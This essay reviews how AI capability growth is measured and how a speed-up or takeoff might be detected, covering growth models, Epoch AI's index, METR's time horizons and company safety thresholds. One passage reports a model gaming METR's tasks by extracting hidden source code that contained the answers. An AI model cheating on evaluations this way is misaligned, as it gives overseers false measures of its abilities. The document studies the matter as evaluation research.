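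Christiano did not think this favoured sudden change. He compared Roodman's model with a series of three exponentials, which has more adjustable numbers and so should fit better even if it is wrong. The series also fits the more reliable data after 1500 badly, because growth kept rising. He added that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, since causes that vary separately tend to produce continuous change. If growth did jump, he guessed that a small group had been growing much faster than the rest of the world until it became a large part of the total.

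Garfinkel answered that a phase change lasting several centuries would also produce rising growth after 1500. New World crops such as maize and potatoes boosted population in that period, which makes the underlying pattern harder to see. He also thought the causes were linked, so they could well have changed together. Christiano is right that extra causes do not by themselves make a change sudden, but the data after 1500 are weak evidence against Garfinkel because both views predict acceleration then. Garfinkel considered the two views about equally plausible.

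The dispute matters less for forecasts than it might seem. Christiano concluded from history only that rapid acceleration may or may not come soon, and that one should look at the technology. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* similarly argues that growth has sped up greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another such acceleration.

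### From land to labour

One possible cause of a phase change is that the economy stops depending on something it cannot make more of. In the model that Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson used to date the start of growth, output depends on productivity A, land Z and labour L:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

Land is fixed, so if labour grows by 1%, output grows by only (1−α)%. Fuller versions include capital, but the same limit applies when labour and capital grow together.

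Because coal loosened the dependence on land, Bouscasse and colleagues let α change after 1760 and used rents to estimate how far it fell. Rents rose only modestly, even though many more workers and much more capital were using the same land. They should have risen steeply if land had remained as important.

As a rough illustration, suppose population and capital both grow 1.3% a year. If α is 0.5, fixed land takes 0.65 percentage points a year off growth in output per head. If α drops to 0.1, it takes off only 0.13. Growth per head therefore rises by about half a point without faster technical progress, so an observer who looked only for faster invention would miss it. That rise is roughly two-thirds of the increase that Crafts and Mills date to 1822.

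Today the scarce input is labour. Machines can make more machines, but the number of workers grows slowly. Let λ be the exponent on labour, which in a competitive economy equals labour's share of income. With a constant workforce, and once capital has had time to adjust, output grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by λ. If productivity grows 1% a year, the results are:

| Labour's share | Long-run growth of output |
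|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |

Halving labour's share from 60% to 30% only doubles growth. The effect becomes large when production needs almost no labour, and if it needs none, growth can keep rising as productivity improves. For AI to cause this, the AI sector would have to become most of the economy. It would also have to need very little labour throughout its supply chain, including chip factories, construction sites and power stations, since a company whose software runs without staff may still depend on thousands of electricians.

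The parallel with land has limits. Labour has many more uses than land, and as some goods become cheap, spending may shift to services such as health care that still need people. Labour's share of income could then stay high even if AI took over many tasks. Capital also takes time to build, so growth could lag well behind the technology.

### Jumps in past technologies

World output is only one series, with a few possible breaks. AI Impacts examined a larger sample of 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It found 88 jumps that came at least ten years ahead of trend, 39 of them at least a hundred years ahead. Only 14 of those 39 departed clearly from a well-established trend, and they came from ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The highest explosive power per unit of weight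 had risen about fourfold in a thousand years when the first nuclear weapons raised it roughly 2,000-fold.

How often a trend jumped depended on what it measured:

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
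| How well a product does its job, such as cotton ginned per person | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Others, including prices, whole industries and death rates | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were common in single features, which engineers can push to extremes by sacrificing other features, but much rarer in measures closer to usefulness. There are few cases, but they suggest that an AI system could leap ahead on one benchmark without a similar leap in economic value. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition up to 2012, had a jump of ten years. The image recognition trend ended with the neural network AlexNet winning the leading competition, but there were only two earlier years to compare it with.

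These frequencies are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps and chose cases that looked likely to show one. It counted a large and clear jump in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If closer study confirmed a third of those, the rate would be 8%, and the post suggests even this may be too high. Records are also sparse for early periods, and researchers had to judge by eye what trend people should have expected.

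A jump may also be the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Those 14 make up most of the 20 trends that had jumps. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking. The method may explain part of the overlap, because the first record on a steep new trend will often be years ahead of the old trend.

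### What an observer would see first

If growth is hyperbolic, faster growth in total output gives warning of a takeoff. In the example with b = 0.5, growth reaches 10% a year twenty years before the limit and 20% ten years before. Output completes a four-year doubling more than six years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is gradual by Christiano's test, as it is for any b below 2. Growth since 1990 has been too slow to fit this pattern, so the national accounts currently show no such warning.

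In Hanson's model, growth in total output speeds up with much less warning. In one illustration, a new growth mode raises the existing growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, which would take growth of 5% a year to only 5.3%. If the increase kept multiplying at that pace, it would nearly double the growth rate in 2042 and raise it more than tenfold in 2043. The economy would double within a year before it had completed a four-year doubling, which makes this a fast takeoff. By 2047, output would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson again expected the change to take about five years.

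Earlier notice would have to come from a small part of the economy that was already growing at the new rate. Hanson's historical candidate is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750. World output at that time took about a century to double. His modern candidate was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one or two years for decades. But Hanson points out that fast-growing activities almost always slow down when they run into the limits of the wider economy. We would therefore expect fast growth in AI before either a takeoff or an ordinary boom.

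On the phase-change view, growth figures give little warning of a sudden change, because the old trend doesn't indicate when a limit on growth will be removed. An observer has to know what the limit is and watch whether it is weakening. If the limit is labour, the sign to look for is labour making up a falling share of the cost of AI and everything needed to produce it, while AI's share of the economy rises. Labour's share of the whole economy would change later, because a small AI sector hardly affects the average.

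Some jumps in past technologies were also predictable from a related trend. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft was about as fast as an ocean liner but could not fly far. Aircraft kept getting faster, and when they could cover the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic in 1919, the record speed for crossing it jumped to about four times that of the fastest liner. Someone who followed the speed and range of aircraft could have seen this jump coming, even though the crossing record itself had shown only eighty years of slow improvement by ships.

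## AI capability indices and the search for a break

AI ability has no natural unit, as speed has miles per hour, so anyone looking for a break in its growth must first build a scale from test results. Epoch AI and METR do this in different ways, and both have found signs that progress sped up around 2024. It is harder to establish whether progress sped up again in 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was well above the company's own trend.

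### How test scores become one number

The ECI assumes that a single number describes each model's ability, while each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* connects them with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens out towards 0% and 100%:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. With a slope of 2, more capable models score as follows:

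| Ability minus difficulty | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Equal steps in ability add 23 percentage points to the score, then 15, 7 and 3. On this benchmark alone, steady progress would look like a slowdown. The index corrects for that, but the correction also magnifies errors near the ceiling, where a few faulty questions can shift the ability estimate as much as a large real gain lower down.

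A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The published version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets both by convention. One unit on the paper's original scale is about 24 ECI points.

The fit does not use release dates, so it is a real finding that the record-setting models lie close to a straight line over time, rising about 13 ECI points a year. When the researchers allowed one bend in the line, it came in April 2024, and the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 16.

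OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, in September 2024. The estimated break is earlier, but reasoning models could still be the cause. Suppose they brought a jump of 3 points and also raised the pace by 8 points a year. Two joined lines cannot include a jump, so they can reach the later points only by bending early. The new line, extended backwards, meets the old one 3/8 of a year, or four and a half months, before the real change.

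### Choices that create or hide a break

The choice of benchmarks affects the ECI much as cotton's weight affects the British indices. Epoch AI uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower overall score of 164 but leads on software engineering with 167. If Epoch AI added mathematics benchmarks just as progress in mathematics sped up, the index could start rising faster while progress in software engineering stayed steady.

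The scale is a deeper problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal intervals, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of heating. Without equal intervals, whether a new model counts as a large or small advance depends on the scale chosen for the vertical axis.

METR's time horizon seems to avoid this by measuring tasks in human working time, but multiplying that time by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although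 both are tenfold increases.

This could have produced part of the apparent speed-up in 2024. METR's revised figures put the horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in late 2023 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. In between, models crossed the range where a small gain in ability adds a lot of human time. But the scale cannot explain all of the speed-up, because the horizon kept doubling quickly after it passed 30 minutes, and the ECI, which does not use human times, bends at about the same date.

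Analysts also have to choose which models to include. Including only models that set a record removes weak and cheap ones, whose number varies from year to year, but it makes the result sensitive to how often companies release models. Suppose the ability of companies' best internal models rises steadily by 12 points a year. If companies release once a year, the best public model is on average half a year old and 6 points behind. If they switch to monthly releases, it is on average only half a point behind. The public record then gains an extra 5.5 points even though research has not sped up.

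*How to game the METR plot* raises a similar objection to METR's selection of models, pointing out that METR adds models mainly when it expects them to set a record. This selection, the assumed logistic curve and the small number of long tasks together make it likely that a model that solves one more task will land near the existing trend.

### Epoch AI's test of four measures

The most careful search for a break so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves:

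| Curve | What it implies about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | Constant, or changing once at a date estimated from the data |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
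| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Heads for infinity at a definite date |

Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later results, to avoid favouring the more flexible ones. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured the error over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. It also tried four ways of preparing the data: only record-setting models, the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a daily record that stays flat between releases, and a daily record that rises evenly between them. The last guards against the effect of more frequent releases.

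The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a straight line from 2023. The reasoning split predicted best across the three. On that curve, reasoning models start with a one-off jump in level and then break from the earlier trend, improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models did. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

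Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. Epoch AI withheld later scores when it fitted the lines, but the idea of splitting the models at this point still came from hindsight. "Reasoning" is also a loose label, because within the same few months companies gave models more computing power to answer each question and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

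The three measures are also not fully independent evidence, because the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index. Epoch AI warns that all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Companies have targeted both fields. Progress may have sped up less, or not at all, on work that is harder to check.

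The WeirdML index showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have recently trained them for. The index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converted the same benchmark into human working time and again found that one curve fitted well from June 2023 to February 2026. This adds little independent evidence, since the scores come from the same benchmark and the human times are not based on direct measurements.

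### How METR's time horizon changed

METR's first published trend, a doubling every seven months, covered models from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the old descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat.

| | Original version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
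| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks timed on humans | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates before 2023 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

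The revision lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made the curve steeper. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old tasks and 59-fold on the new ones. METR attributes most of the change to the mix of tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The British revisions instead raised the starting point and flattened the curve.

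A forecaster could now use the same series to project growth of either 3.6 times a year (a doubling every 196 days) or 17 times a year (a doubling every 89 days). *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, estimated about 10 times a year and predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly.

A commenter on that post pointed out that the horizon at 80% success has a different shape. It looked stagnant after GPT-4, rose quickly with the first reasoning models, and then seemed to return to its earlier slope at a higher level. If so, the 80% horizon had a level jump, while the 50% horizon had a trend break. The two had previously moved together, and several commenters suspected that the latest 50% estimates were noisy.

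### Witkin's objections

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the series is too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion, partly because of its tasks. A computer scores all of them, a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few, and none involves working with or against other people or AI agents. METR rated its own tasks for "messiness", meaning resemblance to real work, and no model in its original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the main group of tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

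Witkin's more serious criticism concerns the human completion times. The original version used 286 successful attempts on the 97 tasks in this group, or about three per task. METR found the engineers largely through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. Witkin thinks hourly pay encouraged them to work slowly. On some tasks from METR's own software, the people who maintained it finished 5 to 18 times faster than the hired engineers.

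Defenders of the graph answer that such errors affect all the tasks alike and so don't change the trend. METR's original paper makes a similar argument about a tenfold error in the horizons, which would move a forecast by just under two years if horizons double every seven months. Witkin replies that the errors may grow with task length, because expertise saves more time on a long task. Suppose experts need 30 minutes for a "one-hour" task but only two hours for an "eight-hour" one. Horizons that appeared to double three times, from one hour to eight, would really have doubled twice, and the true doubling time would be 50% longer.

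METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication. In a January 2026 note, one of its researchers conceded part of the case, stressing that the time horizon is imprecise and does not measure how long an AI model can work alone (METR, 2026). METR also says on its website that its human times are probably too long for an expert, and compares them to those of a new employee or freelancer unfamiliar with the project. Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the graph's creators has explained why he thinks its central findings withstand the criticism.

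*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested part of the dispute. METR's published intervals treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks with only a rough time estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

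This is good evidence that random errors in the human times have not created the trend. It does not settle Witkin's point about expertise, because the public data do not show whether better engineers worked on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check. An error that changed suddenly at some task length could also create a false break. This is most likely to happen above eight hours, where METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks and estimated the rest. The newest models had reached that range by early 2026.

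### The ceiling in 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because so few tasks were long enough to test the model.

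| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
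| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

Before METR published a time horizon for Mythos Preview, several analysts projected one from index scores. One interpreted Anthropic's results as 8.6 months of progress in two months. If horizons double every three months, that is 2.9 doublings, which would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 87. Todd expected about 40 hours in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) fitted horizons to the general test scores of 19 models and projected 16 hours.

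METR added the model in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. This matches Donahue's projection, but Todd's also lies within the interval. The projection of 87 hours lies outside it, but METR could hardly have confirmed a figure that high because its longest task takes about 30 hours. The three projections span more than two doublings, or at least half a year of progress at the recent pace.

Time horizons are also hard to measure when a model cheats. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored those attempts, and METR considered none of the estimates robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model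 was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about one working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time is close to those METR found for 2023–25, so the new tasks give no sign of a second break in 2026.

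Models did worse where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI, where the two top models on the ECI did not meet the standard expected of employees.

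*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares the METR trend with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would affect only the level of the series, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizons between June and October. The comparison covers only a few months and mixes clean test tasks with messy real ones, so it is better evidence about how useful current models are than about a change in trend.

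### Was Mythos a jump or a break?

Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, and on this index Mythos Preview was clearly above trend. Anthropic tried two dates for a break. With a break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose by a factor of 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4. The estimates differ so much because the new pace in the second is based on only two months of progress.

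Todd listed four possible explanations. First, the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up with its competitors. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which would make gains arrive sooner. Third, the model might have learned general skills that let it complete ever longer tasks. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two most plausible, and noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model.

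Later releases can distinguish these explanations. New models should return to the old line if the gain was a fluke, and rise further and further above it if the trend has broken. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old line. This suggests that the gain was specific to the larger model and not shared by all of Anthropic's new models. It is little evidence for or against a trend break, because Mythos had no time to speed up research on Opus 4.7.

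The ECI allows a rough check across companies. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 150 by definition. The third column shows the levels the frontier would have reached if it had continued from there at 16 points a year, the pace since 2024.

| Model | Date | Expected from the 2024–25 pace | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 161 | about 161, by an outside estimate |
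| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 164 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 166 |

The estimate for Mythos is converted from Anthropic's scores, and Todd thinks it is slightly too high. The line, which starts at GPT-5, may also be off by a few points. But if the rate of progress across the industry had doubled in October 2025, the frontier would have been above 180 by September 2026. Benchmarks close to their ceiling could hide part of a speed-up, though probably not 15 points.

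The speed-up has lasted longer on Anthropic's own index. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. According to dprkay, METR argues against a jump alone. The replot depends partly on guesses about which unnamed models in the graph belong to the Mythos line.

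The evidence for Anthropic therefore favours a level jump together with a moderate trend break, while the ECI shows neither for the industry as a whole. Both results can be correct, because Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier for a while. Todd also guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other tasks in which a model works independently for a long time. A break confined to such tasks would be clear in that index but much less so in the ECI, where mathematics counts for more at the top of the scale.

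## How soon a speed-up in AI could be detected

It took months of later releases to judge whether Mythos Preview was a jump, a break or both. An observer who required less evidence would have decided sooner, but would also report some speed-ups that never happened.

### Delay and false alarms

The running-sum rule, or CUSUM, makes this trade-off explicit. Factories have used it since the 1950s to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Suppose an AI index has been gaining 1 point a month, and an observer wants to know if the pace doubles. Each month the observer subtracts 1.5 (halfway between the old pace and the new) from the latest gain and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, they reset it to zero. The observer raises the alarm when the sum reaches a chosen level, here 3 points.

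| Month | Gain | Gain minus 1.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

In this example, the pace doubles in month 3 and the alarm sounds in month 7. The sum keeps returning to zero at the old pace, because a typical gain is below 1.5, but climbs by about half a point a month at the new pace.

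A higher alarm level means a longer wait but fewer false alarms. If the typical random error in a month's gain is 1 point, the averages are roughly as follows:

| Alarm level | Delay after the pace doubles | Time between false alarms | Chance of a false alarm in a year with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 months | 3 years | 25% |
| 3 points | 6 months | 10 years | 9% |
| 4 points | 8 months | 28 years | 3% |
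| 5 points | 10 months | 78 years | 1% |

Each extra point adds two months to the delay but makes false alarms about three times rarer. If the typical error were 2 points instead of 1, keeping false alarms to one in ten years would mean waiting about 16 months instead of six. The figures also assume that each month's error lasts. A break is easier to detect when errors fade, which is why the British break of 1822 could have taken 9 years to show if errors faded, or 62 if they lasted.

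### A simulated doubling

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested detection on synthetic data with a known speed-up date. It simulated models, for example 600 over ten years, whose ability rose linearly until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast. It added random noise and about 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty, scored each model on a random quarter of them, and dropped scores close to 0% or 100%.

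They then set the true abilities aside and estimated them from the scores, as the ECI does for real models. They fitted two joined lines to the frontier models, used a computer to find the date of the bend, and declared a speed-up if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor. In their main example, the method detected the doubling about three months after it began.

Noise affected the detection delay most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The share of models that sped up had the second-largest effect, with detection 27% faster when all of them did than when only a quarter did (an appendix gives the smaller share as a tenth). The size of the speed-up hardly mattered, which surprised the researchers. A quadrupling was only slightly quicker to detect than a doubling, probably because any fit needs several models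 from after the speed-up began.

Detecting a speed-up this quickly came with a high rate of false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, the method still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The new slope is estimated from only a few months of data, so its random error is large. Twice as many months would cut that error to about a third.

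An observer might think there is a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress has just doubled. If the method always catches a real doubling, an alarm should raise that probability to only 40% with a false-alarm rate of 38%, or to 64% with a rate of 14%. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to flag possible speed-ups for further investigation. They call it ad hoc and suggest that established methods of sequential testing, such as CUSUM, might do better. Epoch AI's 2026 study took a step in this direction by using a statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity to decide whether to include a break at all.

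The method would also have missed the real 1.95-fold speed-up of April 2024, because the researchers had set the threshold at 2. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered that factor to about 1.7. A threshold of 2 is poorly suited to detecting a doubling, because a true doubling exceeds it only when random error pushes the estimate upwards.

### Where real data differ

The simulated benchmarks get harder at a steady rate. This assumption is harmless for the first few months after a speed-up, because models have not yet become too capable for the tests. Real benchmarks, however, are released in batches, and the hardest ones are the least well measured. The researchers think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. When better models arrive and these estimates change, the scores of the latest models, which detection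 depends on, may change too.

Releases are also less frequent in reality. Sixty models a year would give 15 in three months, but Anthropic released only three record-setting models of its own between late November 2025 and early April 2026, so anyone tracking a single company gets about one new data point every two months. Pooling all companies gives more data points but can hide a speed-up at one of them. If a company 5 points behind the frontier doubles its pace from 16 ECI points a year to 32, it needs nearly four months to catch up, and a test that uses only frontier models would miss the speed-up until then.

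The false-alarm test covered steady progress but not one-time jumps in level. An index that rises 16 points a year gains 4 points in three months. If a single model adds another 5 points, the gain is 9, and progress looks 2.25 times as fast. Over a full year, the same jump makes progress look only 1.3 times as fast. Three months is therefore too soon to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change in pace, however good the benchmarks are.

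Finally, the simulation counts time from a model's release, but companies use their models internally first. If they do so for two months, a speed-up that the simulation detects in three months would take five months from first internal use to show up in a public index. Even outsiders with special access are limited in what they can publish. In its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's threshold for faster progress, but the review did not come out until November.

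### Acceleration that itself increases

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes looking for a "jolt", meaning that acceleration is increasing. The pace of progress is the first derivative of ability, acceleration is the second, and a jolt is a positive third derivative. If the pace rises by 5 points a year every year, acceleration is constant and there is no jolt.

In simulations, Orban's method detected 95% of jolts with a 5% false-alarm rate when there was little noise, and 85% with a 15% false-alarm rate when there was a lot. Orban has not applied it to real AI results, for lack of a suitable long record. A jolt is defined by a positive third derivative, which ordinary exponential growth also has, so, as Orban acknowledges, a jolt alone does not mean that doubling times are shrinking.

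The lack of data is a serious obstacle. To measure a pace, one compares two readings. To measure acceleration, one compares two paces, and to measure a jolt, two accelerations. Random errors accumulate with each comparison, while over a short period the effect being measured is tiny. Suppose an index gives one reading a month, each off by about 1 point, and an analyst fits a straight line, a quadratic curve or a cubic curve. The typical errors are:

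| Quantity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace (points a year) | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Acceleration (change in pace, per year) | 7.9 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| Jolt (change in acceleration, per year) | 96 | 8.2 | 0.72 |

An effect of size 4 is detectable under the two-standard-error rule once its standard error falls to 2. This takes well under a year for the pace, about 1.7 years for acceleration and three years for a jolt. More frequent releases help little, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings. Detecting the jolt within one year would require about 2,000 times as many readings.

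### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies have written definitions of a speed-up into their safety policies, as thresholds that call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one at two years of progress in one year, based on the average rate from 2018 to early 2024. It measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and, by an informal estimate, 3-fold from improvements made after the main training. Two years of progress in one would therefore be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

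Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for progress in AI capabilities as a whole. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at least twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes this test as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Alternatively, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

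Doubling progress is a stricter condition than doubling what researchers get done, because twice as much work may not bring twice the progress. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold.

Anthropic added the comparison with the fastest past rate in July. Suppose progress would have slowed from 16 points a year to 8 without AI, and help from AI keeps it at 16. The pace is then double what it would have been without AI, which was enough to meet the numerical test in the April version, but the July version requires 32 points a year. Anthropic made the change because progress in such a case might simply continue at a steady rate, while the threshold is meant to capture the start of AI rapidly improving itself. As a result, AI could be contributing a great deal to research without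 triggering the threshold. Anthropic had already reworded the definition in April, after readers asked for clearer language, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The words "expect" and "plausible" both shorten the delay in detecting a speed-up, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a long record or prove the cause, but they also leave more to judgment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

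### A common threshold that looks backward

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that outsiders could check, starting from the companies' own wording. OpenAI's policy refers to a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If "several months" means three, OpenAI's threshold implies 15 months' progress in three months, a gain of 12 months over the old trend. Doubling the pace for a year, as in Anthropic's threshold, also gains 12 months.

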